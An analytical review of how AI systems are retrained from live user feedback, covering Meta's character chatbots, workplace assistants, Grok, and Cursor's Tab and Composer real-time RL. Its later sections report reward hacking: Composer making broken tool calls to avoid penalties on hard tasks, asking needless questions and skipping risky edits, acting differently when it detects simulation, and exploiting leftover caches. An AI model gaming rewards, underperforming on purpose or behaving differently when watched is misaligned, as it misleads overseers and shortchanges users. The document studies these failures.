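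Most of the gains in following instructions came before launch. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the score rose from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V7, the last version before public access, but only to 86.7% by V14. The general-purpose Llama model they were built from scored 87.5%, higher than any of these versions. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% for V2 to 5.8% for V8, which came out three weeks after launch. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

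Live traffic was more clearly useful for finding faults. The model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected examples of this, corrected the reward model's bias towards English, and cut the failure rate on a hard test set from 75% to 1.5%. They also reduced endless repetition in live conversations by 57.8%. A team testing mainly in English would probably have missed the Hindi fault, though developers could in principle have found both faults without users.

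Programming ability got worse without any effect on the main results. The score on MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, fell from 70.0% for V8 to 55.8% for V14. This may not have mattered, since few people ask a fictional character to write code. But an engagement test would be a poor way to detect such a loss in a product where programming ability did matter.

### How V12 failed

V12 was the one clear failure. It lowered depth by 2.9% and left breadth unchanged, although the reward model for user traffic scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts, the highest win rate of any version. A second reward model, which compares two responses directly, gave it a win rate of 66.8%. On internal traffic, however, V12 won only 43.7% of comparisons with its predecessor.

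Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is a learned estimate of what annotators prefer, and it is most reliable for responses similar to those they have judged. V12's training pushed the chat model toward responses for which the estimate was poor, so the model's reward rose but its conversations did not improve. The second reward model did not reveal the problem, probably because it was trained on much the same data.

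They also blame overuse of emojis, but their figures make this hard to confirm. Emojis appear in 16.7% of V12's responses, compared with 20.2% of V10's, although V12 may have used more emojis per response.

After V12, the team set a ceiling of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. If earlier successful versions won 50 to 65% of comparisons, a sudden jump to 71% is more likely to mean that training has exploited the reward model than that conversations have become much better.

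The ceiling looks less reliable than Nie and colleagues suggest. They say that V13 to V15 all stayed within it, but V14 exceeded it with a user-traffic win rate of 68.1%, and V14 also produced the largest breadth gain. V11 exceeded it too, so a strict ceiling would have blocked two of the best versions. The gap between win rates on the two kinds of traffic is a better warning sign, at least in this small sample. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The team could have calculated this gap before giving V12 to anyone, but it had no rule based on the gap at the time. Nie and colleagues don't report whether Meta withdrew V12 before V13 arrived 41 days later.

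### Whether engagement is the right target

Breadth and depth measure how much people use the product, not whether they benefit from it. A lonely person who sends a character 200 messages at three in the morning raises depth more than someone who enjoys a short story and then stops for the night. The annotators also rank responses by how engaging they are, so their rankings don't correct for this.

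There is a reasonable case for the target. A conversation with a fictional character has no correct answer to check. Because people are free to leave, coming back the next day is some evidence that they enjoyed it. Annotators also give Meta some protection against training directly on whatever keeps people typing.

Nie and colleagues address this risk with classifiers that check characters when people create or change them, screen live messages, and screen logged conversations before training. The system refuses to publish a new character that fails any required check, and staff review uncertain cases and reported characters. During a conversation, the system blocks unsafe prompts and responses. Each new version must also pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

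These measures are worthwhile, but they mostly address harmful content. They would not detect a problem in a four-hour conversation with a character if each message were acceptable. Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing or dependence, no separate results for the heaviest users, and no safety violation rate for each version. A more agreeable model would score better on several of the qualities they do track, including positive sentiment, which rose from 47% to 63% of responses between V1 and V8. Most people may well find this pleasant, but averages can hide harm to a small, susceptible group, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

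Engagement is therefore a poor target on its own. A 40-day cycle leaves time to gather better evidence than a seven-day test can provide, for example by asking a random sample of users whether they are glad of the time they spent. Meta could also keep a small group of users on an old version for several months and compare their wellbeing with everyone else's.

### Workplace systems with less feedback

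Most organisations have far less traffic than Meta, so the supply of feedback limits how often they can usefully retrain. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes one way to get more feedback from each user. At Airbnb, a model finds relevant policies and drafts replies for customer-support staff. Annotators used to label exported logs in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and each update took three months.

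In the pilot, 40 support workers serving US customers labelled cases as they handled them. The system offered two drafts for each reply. The worker chose the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, marked which retrieved documents were relevant, and added any that were missing. They labelled more than 5,000 cases at about 11 per worker per day, which is about 12 working days for the group. Zhao and colleagues say this shortened the update cycle from months to weeks. Their results cover only one set of retrained models, so they don't show whether quality holds up over many such updates.

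The labels were also better. When reviewers checked them against what the worker had told the customer, agreement on which documents were relevant was 92%, compared with 44% under the old process. This makes sense, since a worker who has just solved a problem knows which policy they used.

The median times for the four extra steps add up to about six minutes per case and the averages to about 16, so 11 cases a day would take between one and three hours. The averages probably include interruptions. Zhao et al. report that participants were about as productive as their colleagues, but warn that people may tire of the extra work over a longer period.

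The retrained system found 70.8% of the relevant documents in its top 75 results, up from 63.4%. Retraining on the old kind of labels would have reached 67.0%, so about half of the gain came from retraining itself rather than from the new labels. A helpfulness score showed a similar pattern, rising from 0.658 to 0.691 with the old labels and to 0.713 with the new ones. The test cases came from the new labelling system, which probably favours the models trained on its labels. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Staff used the model's suggestions 4.5% more often than before, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

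They also found that one signal can correct another. In a separate experiment, training only on the drafts that workers preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only preferred drafts that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy rose to 0.137. Workers put their own work at stake when they send a reply to a customer, but not when they only state a preference. Mixing old and new labels improved the precision of document retrieval by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new labels alone.

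NVIDIA had much less data. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an internal assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as benefits, company policy and IT. More than 30,000 employees have access to it, but about 800 used it each week, asking roughly 2,000 questions. The team collected 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative. If use was steady over the three months in which the negative ratings arrived, people rated about one answer in 21, a far higher rate than for Meta's hearts. Ratings were scarce mainly because employees asked few questions.

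Few of the complaints became training examples. Shukla and colleagues looked for two kinds of error. In a routing error, the assistant sends a question to the wrong specialist component. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. In a rephrasing error, it rewords the search incorrectly, for example by expanding "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". They found 32 usable routing errors and, in a sample of 250 complaints, ten rephrasing errors. They estimated that the two kinds together made up less than a tenth of all complaints.

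A judge model helped find the routing errors, but only 32 of its 140 flags were correct, so 77% were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues nevertheless describe the judge as detecting routing errors at a rate of 77%. They may have confused the false-alarm rate with the detection rate.

The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples and fine-tuned a router with 8 billion weights. The new router matched the 96% accuracy of the old 70-billion-weight router and cut the delay from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. The test may be too easy, because a new router could do well on it mainly by copying the old one. NVInfo received exactly 729 positive ratings, so the other examples were probably questions that the old router had already handled well. They make up 96% of the combined set, the same as the old router's score.

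For rephrasing, the team had a larger model generate 5,000 synthetic examples based on four of the ten errors. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the test set was a held-out part of the same synthetic data. Shukla and colleagues also show two real questions that the assistant now answers correctly, but they don't compare employees' ratings before and after the update, which would have been the most direct test. They recommend staged rollouts.

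Retraining more often would not have helped NVInfo much. Each weekly cycle would have supplied about 38 negative ratings and two or three routing errors. With so few examples, the team could hardly have told whether a new version had fixed anything, let alone whether it had introduced a rare fault.

### Grok's weekly updates

xAI has claimed a faster pace for Grok, a general chatbot with a large public audience. When the company launched the beta of Grok 4.20 in early 2026, Elon Musk said that the model learned quickly and that small updates would therefore follow every week, according to iGuides' *Вышла новая версия Grok. Ответы теперь составляют четыре нейросети!*, an article on a Russian technology site. There appears to be no published method for these weekly updates and no published evaluation of their effects, either from xAI or in a major news outlet.

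xAI's publications support a weaker claim. Its *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) says, in a passage about teaching the model when to refuse, that the company trained it on "a mix of synthetic and production data". Production data normally means data from a live service, so xAI probably did train on some real use, but the phrase doesn't indicate how often or whether the model improved as a result. The company's later card for Grok 4.6 is a little more specific about one source, disclosing extra training on anonymised records of work in Cursor. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had earlier given the company 0 for disclosing the main sources of usage data in its training.

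The updates don't show whether xAI retrains Grok weekly. Grok 4.20 Beta 2 followed a post on X that BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2* dates to March 3, 2026. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists better instruction-following, fewer hallucinations, cleaner mathematical notation and more accurate decisions about when to search for images, but gives no scores. xAI could have made several of these changes in the system prompt or the app, without changing the model's weights. If it did retrain weekly, a seven-day A/B test like Meta's would take up the entire cycle.

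## Hourly and daily updates from accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab has a much shorter cycle than any of these systems. Its model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and predicts what the programmer will do next. Jain reported in September 2025 that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a checkpoint and collecting users' responses for another round of training took 1.5 to 2 hours. At a steady rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, more than NVIDIA's assistant would receive in 200 years, though many of them produce no suggestion.

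### Choosing when to show a suggestion

Often nothing in the code reveals what a programmer will do next. Even a perfect model would be guessing, and a wrong guess is a distraction, so the model should sometimes show nothing. Jain explains how a reward can teach this with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

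$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion earns more on average than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 0.25. It earns an average of 0.15 when $p$ is 0.40 and −0.15 when $p$ is 0.10.

Other rewards set other thresholds. If the reward is $a$ for an accepted suggestion and $-b$ for a rejected one, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is positive when $p$ is above $b/(a+b)$. Rewards of +1 and −1 give a threshold of 50%, and rewards of +0.9 and −0.1 give 10%. The choice is a judgement about programmers' attention, since a 25% threshold means that one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Jain describes the method as targeting a particular accept rate, which is a little loose, because the threshold is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion shown rather than the average. With a 25% threshold, if half of the suggestions shown have a 30% chance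 of acceptance and half have a 70% chance, the overall accept rate is 50%.

The simple reward is also flawed because it ignores how much typing a suggestion saves. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance gets 0.25, even though the function would save far more typing. This is probably one reason Cursor's real reward accounts for a suggestion's size. The real reward also accounts for the model jumping to another place in the code and making more suggestions there. Cursor hasn't published the full formula.

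A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and add a separate filter that hides unpromising suggestions. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot worked this way. A small model computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

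Filters are easier to test and undo than training, because a developer can change the threshold without changing what the model writes. But a filter can only hide a bad suggestion, while training can replace it with a better one. Cursor trained Tab itself so that the model could use what it had learned about code to decide when to make a suggestion.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter trained on 66,329 interactions from a large technology company. On a test set balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions, it predicted the programmer's response correctly 92.2% of the time. The paper reports that this was 140.1% better than the company's existing filter, which implies that the old filter was right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing at random. One of the new filter's most important inputs was the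 programmer's past accept rate, so it may hide a good suggestion from someone who has rejected many bad ones.

### How accepted suggestions change the weights

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the model's weights to raise its average reward. The formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

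The model's weights are $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ is its average reward. The situation $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, and $P$ describes how often each situation comes up. The action $a$ is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current model takes that action. The reward is $R(s,a)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over situations and the current model's actions.

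The last term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is therefore the change in weights that would make an action more likely. The formula multiplies that change by the reward, so the update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Cursor can estimate the average from its logs because it knows what Tab suggested and what the programmer did, and can compute how probable the suggestion was.

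Showing nothing earns a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the average directly. Tab becomes more likely to show nothing only because rejected suggestions become less likely. When Tab shows nothing, the log can't show whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If Tab wrongly stopped making suggestions in some rare programming language, it would collect very little evidence of the mistake. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness in the model's actions partly for this reason.

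### Why old logs mislead

The formula averages over actions by the current model, but after an update the logs contain actions by the previous one. For example, suppose Tab always shows one of two edits in some situation. Programmers accept the good edit 40% of the time and the bad edit 10% of the time, so under Jain's example reward the edits have average rewards of 0.15 and −0.15. The old model showed the good edit 20% of the time, and the new model shows it 80% of the time. The average reward in the old log is −0.09, but the new model would average +0.09.

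The gradient is wrong too. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ controls the choice, and the probability of the good edit is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For the new checkpoint, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is then 0.2 for the good edit and −0.8 for the bad one. The correct gradient uses the new checkpoint's frequencies:

$$0.8 \times 0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.15) \times (-0.8) = 0.048$$

The old log contains the good edit 20% of the time and the bad one 80% of the time, which gives

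$$0.2 \times 0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times (-0.15) \times (-0.8) = 0.102$$

The next update would be more than twice as strong as it should be, and it would mostly correct a mistake that the model has largely stopped making. More data from the old checkpoint would not help, because the update's error is a bias. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping Composer's data fresh. They say off-policy training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

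The usual correction is importance weighting. The developer multiplies each logged example by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

In the example, the good edit gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the bad edit gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighting removes the bias and returns the gradient to 0.048.

But the estimate is now noisier. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

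$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A log of 1,000 suggestions from the old checkpoint contains about 200 good edits and 800 bad ones, so its effective sample size is about 308. The problem grows with the length of the output, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If an update makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is about 131. Tab's suggestions are mostly short, so its weights would probably be easier to manage than a chatbot's.

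Developers often cap extreme weights or discard the examples that have them. This reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias, and it does not always work. Huang and colleagues trained a model on maths problems using data up to ten updates old, with capped weights. The effective sample size collapsed, and the model's accuracy then fell sharply. They kept training stable, even with data 128 updates old, by taking smaller steps whenever the effective sample size fell and adjusting the rewards to reduce noise. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) describes some newer methods that instead drop the weights and learn from old data directly.

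Cursor avoids most of this trouble with its fast deployments, but they put every checkpoint in front of real users.

### What Tab's results mean

Jain reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes and programmers used the editor equally with each model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The main gain is that programmers had fewer suggestions to reject.

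If programmers accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they accepted 300 out of every 1,000 and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions in the same period, and programmers would accept about 303 and reject 487. That is roughly 30% fewer rejections, an improvement for anyone who finds unwanted suggestions distracting. Rejections would fall by about 23% if the old accept rate was 10%, and by about 43% if it was 50%.

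A filter that removed 21% of the old model's suggestions, and only ones that programmers would have rejected, would have raised the accept rate by 27%, almost as much as the training did. No real filter is that accurate, so the training probably also improved some of the remaining suggestions. But the figures are mainly evidence that Tab got better at withholding suggestions that programmers would reject. It is unclear how much the short update cycle contributed, because Cursor published no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of data all at once.

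Jain's post leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge how safely Cursor released each checkpoint:

- whether a checkpoint had to pass any tests before users received it
- what share of users received each one, and whether that share grew in stages
- how Cursor would notice a bad checkpoint, and how quickly it could roll one back
- how many checkpoints it rejected or withdrew
- how large the final comparison was, and its margin of error
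- whether the accepted code worked, and whether some groups of programmers got worse suggestions.

Cursor may have run these tests without reporting them. Jackson and colleagues mention evaluations before each Composer release. But rollout and data collection already take up Tab's 1.5 to 2 hours, so any test that had to pass before release would need to be short and automatic, or it would lengthen the cycle.

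### An open reproduction without users

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's training loop with open software. The team connected RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, to Continue, an open-source coding assistant. They changed the plugin to report an acceptance when the programmer presses the Tab key, and a rejection when she makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. This rule is workable, but it would record a rejection if someone read a long suggestion for eleven seconds before accepting it.

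RLinf could not use GRPO, the method in Meta's later training rounds, for this live loop because GRPO compares a group of suggestions and a programmer normally sees only one at a time. The team instead chose a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. They left out the second model that PPO usually uses to reduce noise by predicting rewards.

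The team didn't have enough real users, so the experiment replaced programmers with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored each completion from 0 to 10. They used 3,000 Python examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Training raised the average test score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.53 to 6.90. This was slightly above the 6.55 that a model from the same family with 32 billion weights scored without this training.

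This shows that the software can train a model to raise a score. It is much weaker evidence about Tab, because DeepSeek's judgements apparently supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the small model may partly have learned DeepSeek's preferences. The model also had to complete every example, so the experiment couldn't test whether it would learn when to show nothing, which was Tab's main gain. RLinf's proposed release process is more cautious than anything in Jain's post. It would start with users who opt in to experiments and put the new model into production only if an A/B test showed a higher accept rate.

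### Whether fresher data helps

Data can be fresh because the current model produced it or because it reflects what users want now. Several experiments have tested how much the first kind of freshness matters by varying how many times a model's weights change before it generates new responses.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they refreshed the training responses for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Periodic refreshing was much better than no refreshing and almost as good as refreshing at every update. On a maths test, the model scored 53.7% when all the responses came from the original model, 58.9% when they were refreshed every 100 updates and 58.7% when they were refreshed at every update. On open-ended requests, its win rate was 53.2% with no refreshing, 81.6% with refreshing every ten updates and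 83.1% with refreshing at every update. Refreshing every 100 updates made training on these requests unstable, at least with the settings the researchers used.

Other results vary with the training method. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every method tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), Tian, Xie and Wei went much further, refreshing the data only four times in 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times in standard training. Their method matched or beat standard training on four of five models and was about 1.5 times as fast on average. It needed an extra safeguard that ignores a low-scoring response once the model has become very unlikely to write some part of it. Training collapsed when they loosened the usual limits on updates without this safeguard.

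If Cursor updates its model every two hours, it could instead make the day's twelve or so updates from one day's data and deploy only the last version. The experiments suggest this could work, perhaps with some loss of quality, and it would leave more time for tests. A full day's data would also cover programmers in every time zone, whereas a two-hour batch over-represents whoever is at work. However, the experiments used stored prompts and automatic rewards, and programmers' reactions are noisier. Cursor's case for on-policy data is sound, but its evidence doesn't show that the cycle needs to be as short as two hours.

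The second kind of freshness matters most when users' interests change quickly, as they do in shopping. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, before the user types anything. Each day, Taobao uses the latest logs to retrain a separate model that predicts clicks. It then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, and a large part of the reward comes from the predicted chance of a click. Other parts discourage repetition and badly formed lists.

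Taobao can therefore train on a new suggested search without first showing it to anyone. The click model can score whatever the language model writes, so the data stay on-policy within each day's training. However, the language model may learn to exploit errors in the click model, much as V12 seems to have exploited Meta's reward model. Taobao has some protection against a bad update because the suggested searches must compete with those from other systems before users see them.

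Xu and colleagues compared the language model with and without daily updates in a ten-day A/B test. Daily updates improved both the click-through rate and a measure called PVR, which apparently tracks how often the model's searches appear. They show the results in a chart but don't state the size of either gain. A separate thirty-day test found 10.3% more orders attributed to the feature, but that result is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of daily updates. The ten-day test is decent evidence that daily updates are better than none over that period, but it doesn't show that they are better than weekly updates.

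An older paper, *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), compared several update intervals directly. It describes a recommendation system built by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The researchers took seven days of public data on advertising clicks, trained a model on the first five days, and simulated live updates over the last two. At each interval, they tested the current model on the next block of data, then trained it on that block. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

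| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

More frequent updates helped every time, but the gains shrank quickly. Updating every five hours gained 0.24 points over not updating. Going from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and going from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. Liu and colleagues also ran a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14 to 18% a day over batch training. That effect is far larger, but they don't say how old the batch-trained model was. They conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, which seems too strong given the small gain from one hour to 30 minutes.

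These results are also weak evidence about language models. Liu and colleagues point out that a person's interests can change within minutes, while patterns in language barely change over centuries. Programming changes faster than language does, as new libraries appear, but usually over weeks or months.

Every few minutes, ByteDance updates only the entries in its model that represent particular users and items. It updates the shared part of the network once a day because that part changes slowly, and Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the delay. Nearly all of a language model's weights are shared across users, so ByteDance's practice supports daily updates to a model like Tab more strongly than hourly ones.

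## Updating a coding agent every five hours

Cursor has applied the approach it used for Tab to Composer, a coding agent that reads and edits files, runs commands, and searches the programmer's code and the web. Composer's work takes longer to judge than a Tab suggestion, which a programmer accepts or dismisses within seconds. Someone who asks Composer to find out why a payment page is failing, for example, might wait several minutes for the repair. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor could release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, using a method they call "real-time RL".

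### The five-hour cycle

Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. It converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to update all of the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites, which include CursorBench, its own benchmark of coding tasks. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user.

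Jackson and colleagues don't say how far a score must fall to stop a release, how long the tests take or how many checkpoints fail them.

Delivering the new weights takes up very little of the five hours. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, but Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that each update changes them only slightly, so the company sends just the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies the serving software, said that a transfer usually takes less than a minute and that the servers pause for about 30 seconds to swap the weights. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the same interview that real-time RL uses this system too. Most of the cycle must therefore go to collecting responses, training and testing,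 so faster delivery would free almost no extra time for evaluation.

### Why Cursor uses both real and simulated sessions

Composer learns most of its skills in simulation. Each simulated session runs on its own virtual machine, with a codebase, the same tools as the real product and a copy of Cursor's backend. This reproduces the programmer's computer well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. She may give a vague instruction, change her mind halfway through, or reject working code because it doesn't match the rest of the project. Jackson and colleagues consider models that imitate users promising, but say these models inevitably introduce errors. Li and colleagues found that simulated users gave unusually good feedback, which supports that claim.

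Another problem is that Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, Cassano told Sequoia Capital. It then uses tricks that raise its reward there but behaves differently in the real product.

The great advantage of simulation is that the model can attempt the same task many times, perhaps 16 or 128, so training can score each attempt against the group's average. Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If 4 of 16 attempts at a hard task succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If 15 of 16 attempts at an easy task succeed, each success gets only about +0.06, while the one failure gets about −0.94. This scoring distinguishes good work from success on an easy task. A real programmer usually sees only one attempt at her request, so her satisfaction may only mean that the task was easy.

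This is one reason rewards from real use are noisy and Cursor needs large batches. Suppose one way of handling a bug satisfies 62% of programmers and another satisfies 60%. With 100 sessions of each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance can easily hide the 2-point advantage. With 10,000 sessions of each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. If each session uses 100,000 tokens, those 20,000 sessions contain 2 billion tokens, roughly the scale of Cursor's batches.

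Cassano said that because the data are fully on-policy, processors stand idle for long periods waiting for these responses, and each update has to be very large. A training step in simulation takes five to fifteen minutes, so 20 to 60 would fit into one five-hour cycle. Users also won't keep using a bad agent long enough to train it. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation first, then uses real-time RL to improve a model that is already good.

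### What CursorBench tests

CursorBench is the only evaluation suite that Jackson and colleagues name in their account of the cycle, so its coverage matters. Naman Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026) that the company builds it from its own engineers' sessions. A tool traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives Cursor a real request and a solution that an engineer kept. Because most requests have several good solutions, AI agents grade the answers.

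The tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, according to Cursor, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public benchmark of mostly bug fixes. The median description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one example, an engineer complains that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with server logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and discover that a build tool has mistranslated one line, so an old error carries over into later attempts.

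Cursor has separate tests for ambiguous requests, instruction following, code quality and user interruptions. Another test checks that the model doesn't edit code when the user has only asked a question. It is unclear whether all of these tests run in every five-hour cycle.

A benchmark based on Cursor's engineers may miss faults that mainly affect other people, such as a programmer maintaining a hospital's old billing system. Jain also says that experiments on live traffic catch regressions that offline tests miss, for example when a grader approves of the agent's work but programmers find the agent worse to use.

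Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, which keeps it relevant but makes scores from different versions incomparable. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench-3, and Cursor later reported a score of 52.2% on the harder version 3.1. After each refresh, the team has to rerun an older checkpoint on the new tasks before it can tell whether the latest checkpoint is better.

### The Composer 1.5 results

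Jackson and colleagues report three improvements from A/B testing of Composer 1.5 behind Auto:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

They give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or test durations. They also don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of sessions originally contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would reduce it to 6.9%. The changes are probably relative, since latency isn't measured in percentages.

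On that reading, a test would need about 150,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor is probably popular enough to collect that many, so the results may well be statistically reliable.

A more serious concern is that an agent can raise its persistence rate by attempting less. Suppose Composer makes 70 easy edits, of which 95% persist, and 30 risky ones, of which 60% persist, for an overall rate of 84.5%. If it stops making half of the risky edits, the rate rises to 88.8%, but programmers get nine fewer lasting edits. Latency might fall too, since a short reply takes less time than an edit. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against this explanation, because people who asked for an edit and didn't get one would probably complain. But Composer did once learn to avoid risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues don't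 report when this happened or how many edits each version made in the test.

### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like open a file or run a command. A call is invalid if, for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

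Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A session with a broken call never reaches training, so it has no effect on the weights. Training therefore discourages genuine attempts at hard tasks but never discourages broken calls, so the share of broken calls gradually grows. Tab learns to show nothing in much the same way. On a task with a 90% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns an average of +0.8, so training doesn't discourage it.

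Discarding these examples could also make the results look better than they were. Suppose 50 easy sessions average 0.8 and 50 hard ones average −0.6, for an overall average of 0.1. If discarding those with broken calls removes half of the hard sessions, the overall average rises to 0.33, even though programmers with hard tasks are getting less help.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In this example, if a broken call earns −1, a genuine attempt, which earns −0.6, scores higher even on the hard task. A penalty of only −0.5 would leave the incentive to make broken calls. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem or how long it lasted.

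### Needless clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a clarifying question 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, it earns an average of −0.2, so Composer scores higher by asking a question.

Sometimes the programmer needs the agent to ask a question. If her answer raises the chance of a good edit to 80%, the next edit will earn an average of +0.6. But if she has already explained everything, the chance stays at 40%, and asking another question still earns more than editing. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in their reward function, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, so Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

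They noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they haven't published the new formula. One possible fix is to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each question. Ignoring the value of the answer, Composer would then earn more reward by editing than by asking whenever the chance of a good edit was above 35%. But if the penalty were too large, Composer would guess at ambiguous requests when it should ask.

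### Do real users make reward hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL, because the model can exploit flaws in how Cursor collects data, converts it into signals or calculates rewards. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real programmers are trying to finish their work and will react badly, which makes each attempted hack something like a bug report.

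Their two examples only weakly support this. They say that monitoring, rather than complaints, revealed the needless questions, and they don't say what revealed the broken calls. Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulation. During training for Composer 2.5, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache in one task and decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface in another. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company found these problems with AI monitoring tools.

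Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This is true but assumes away the problem, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

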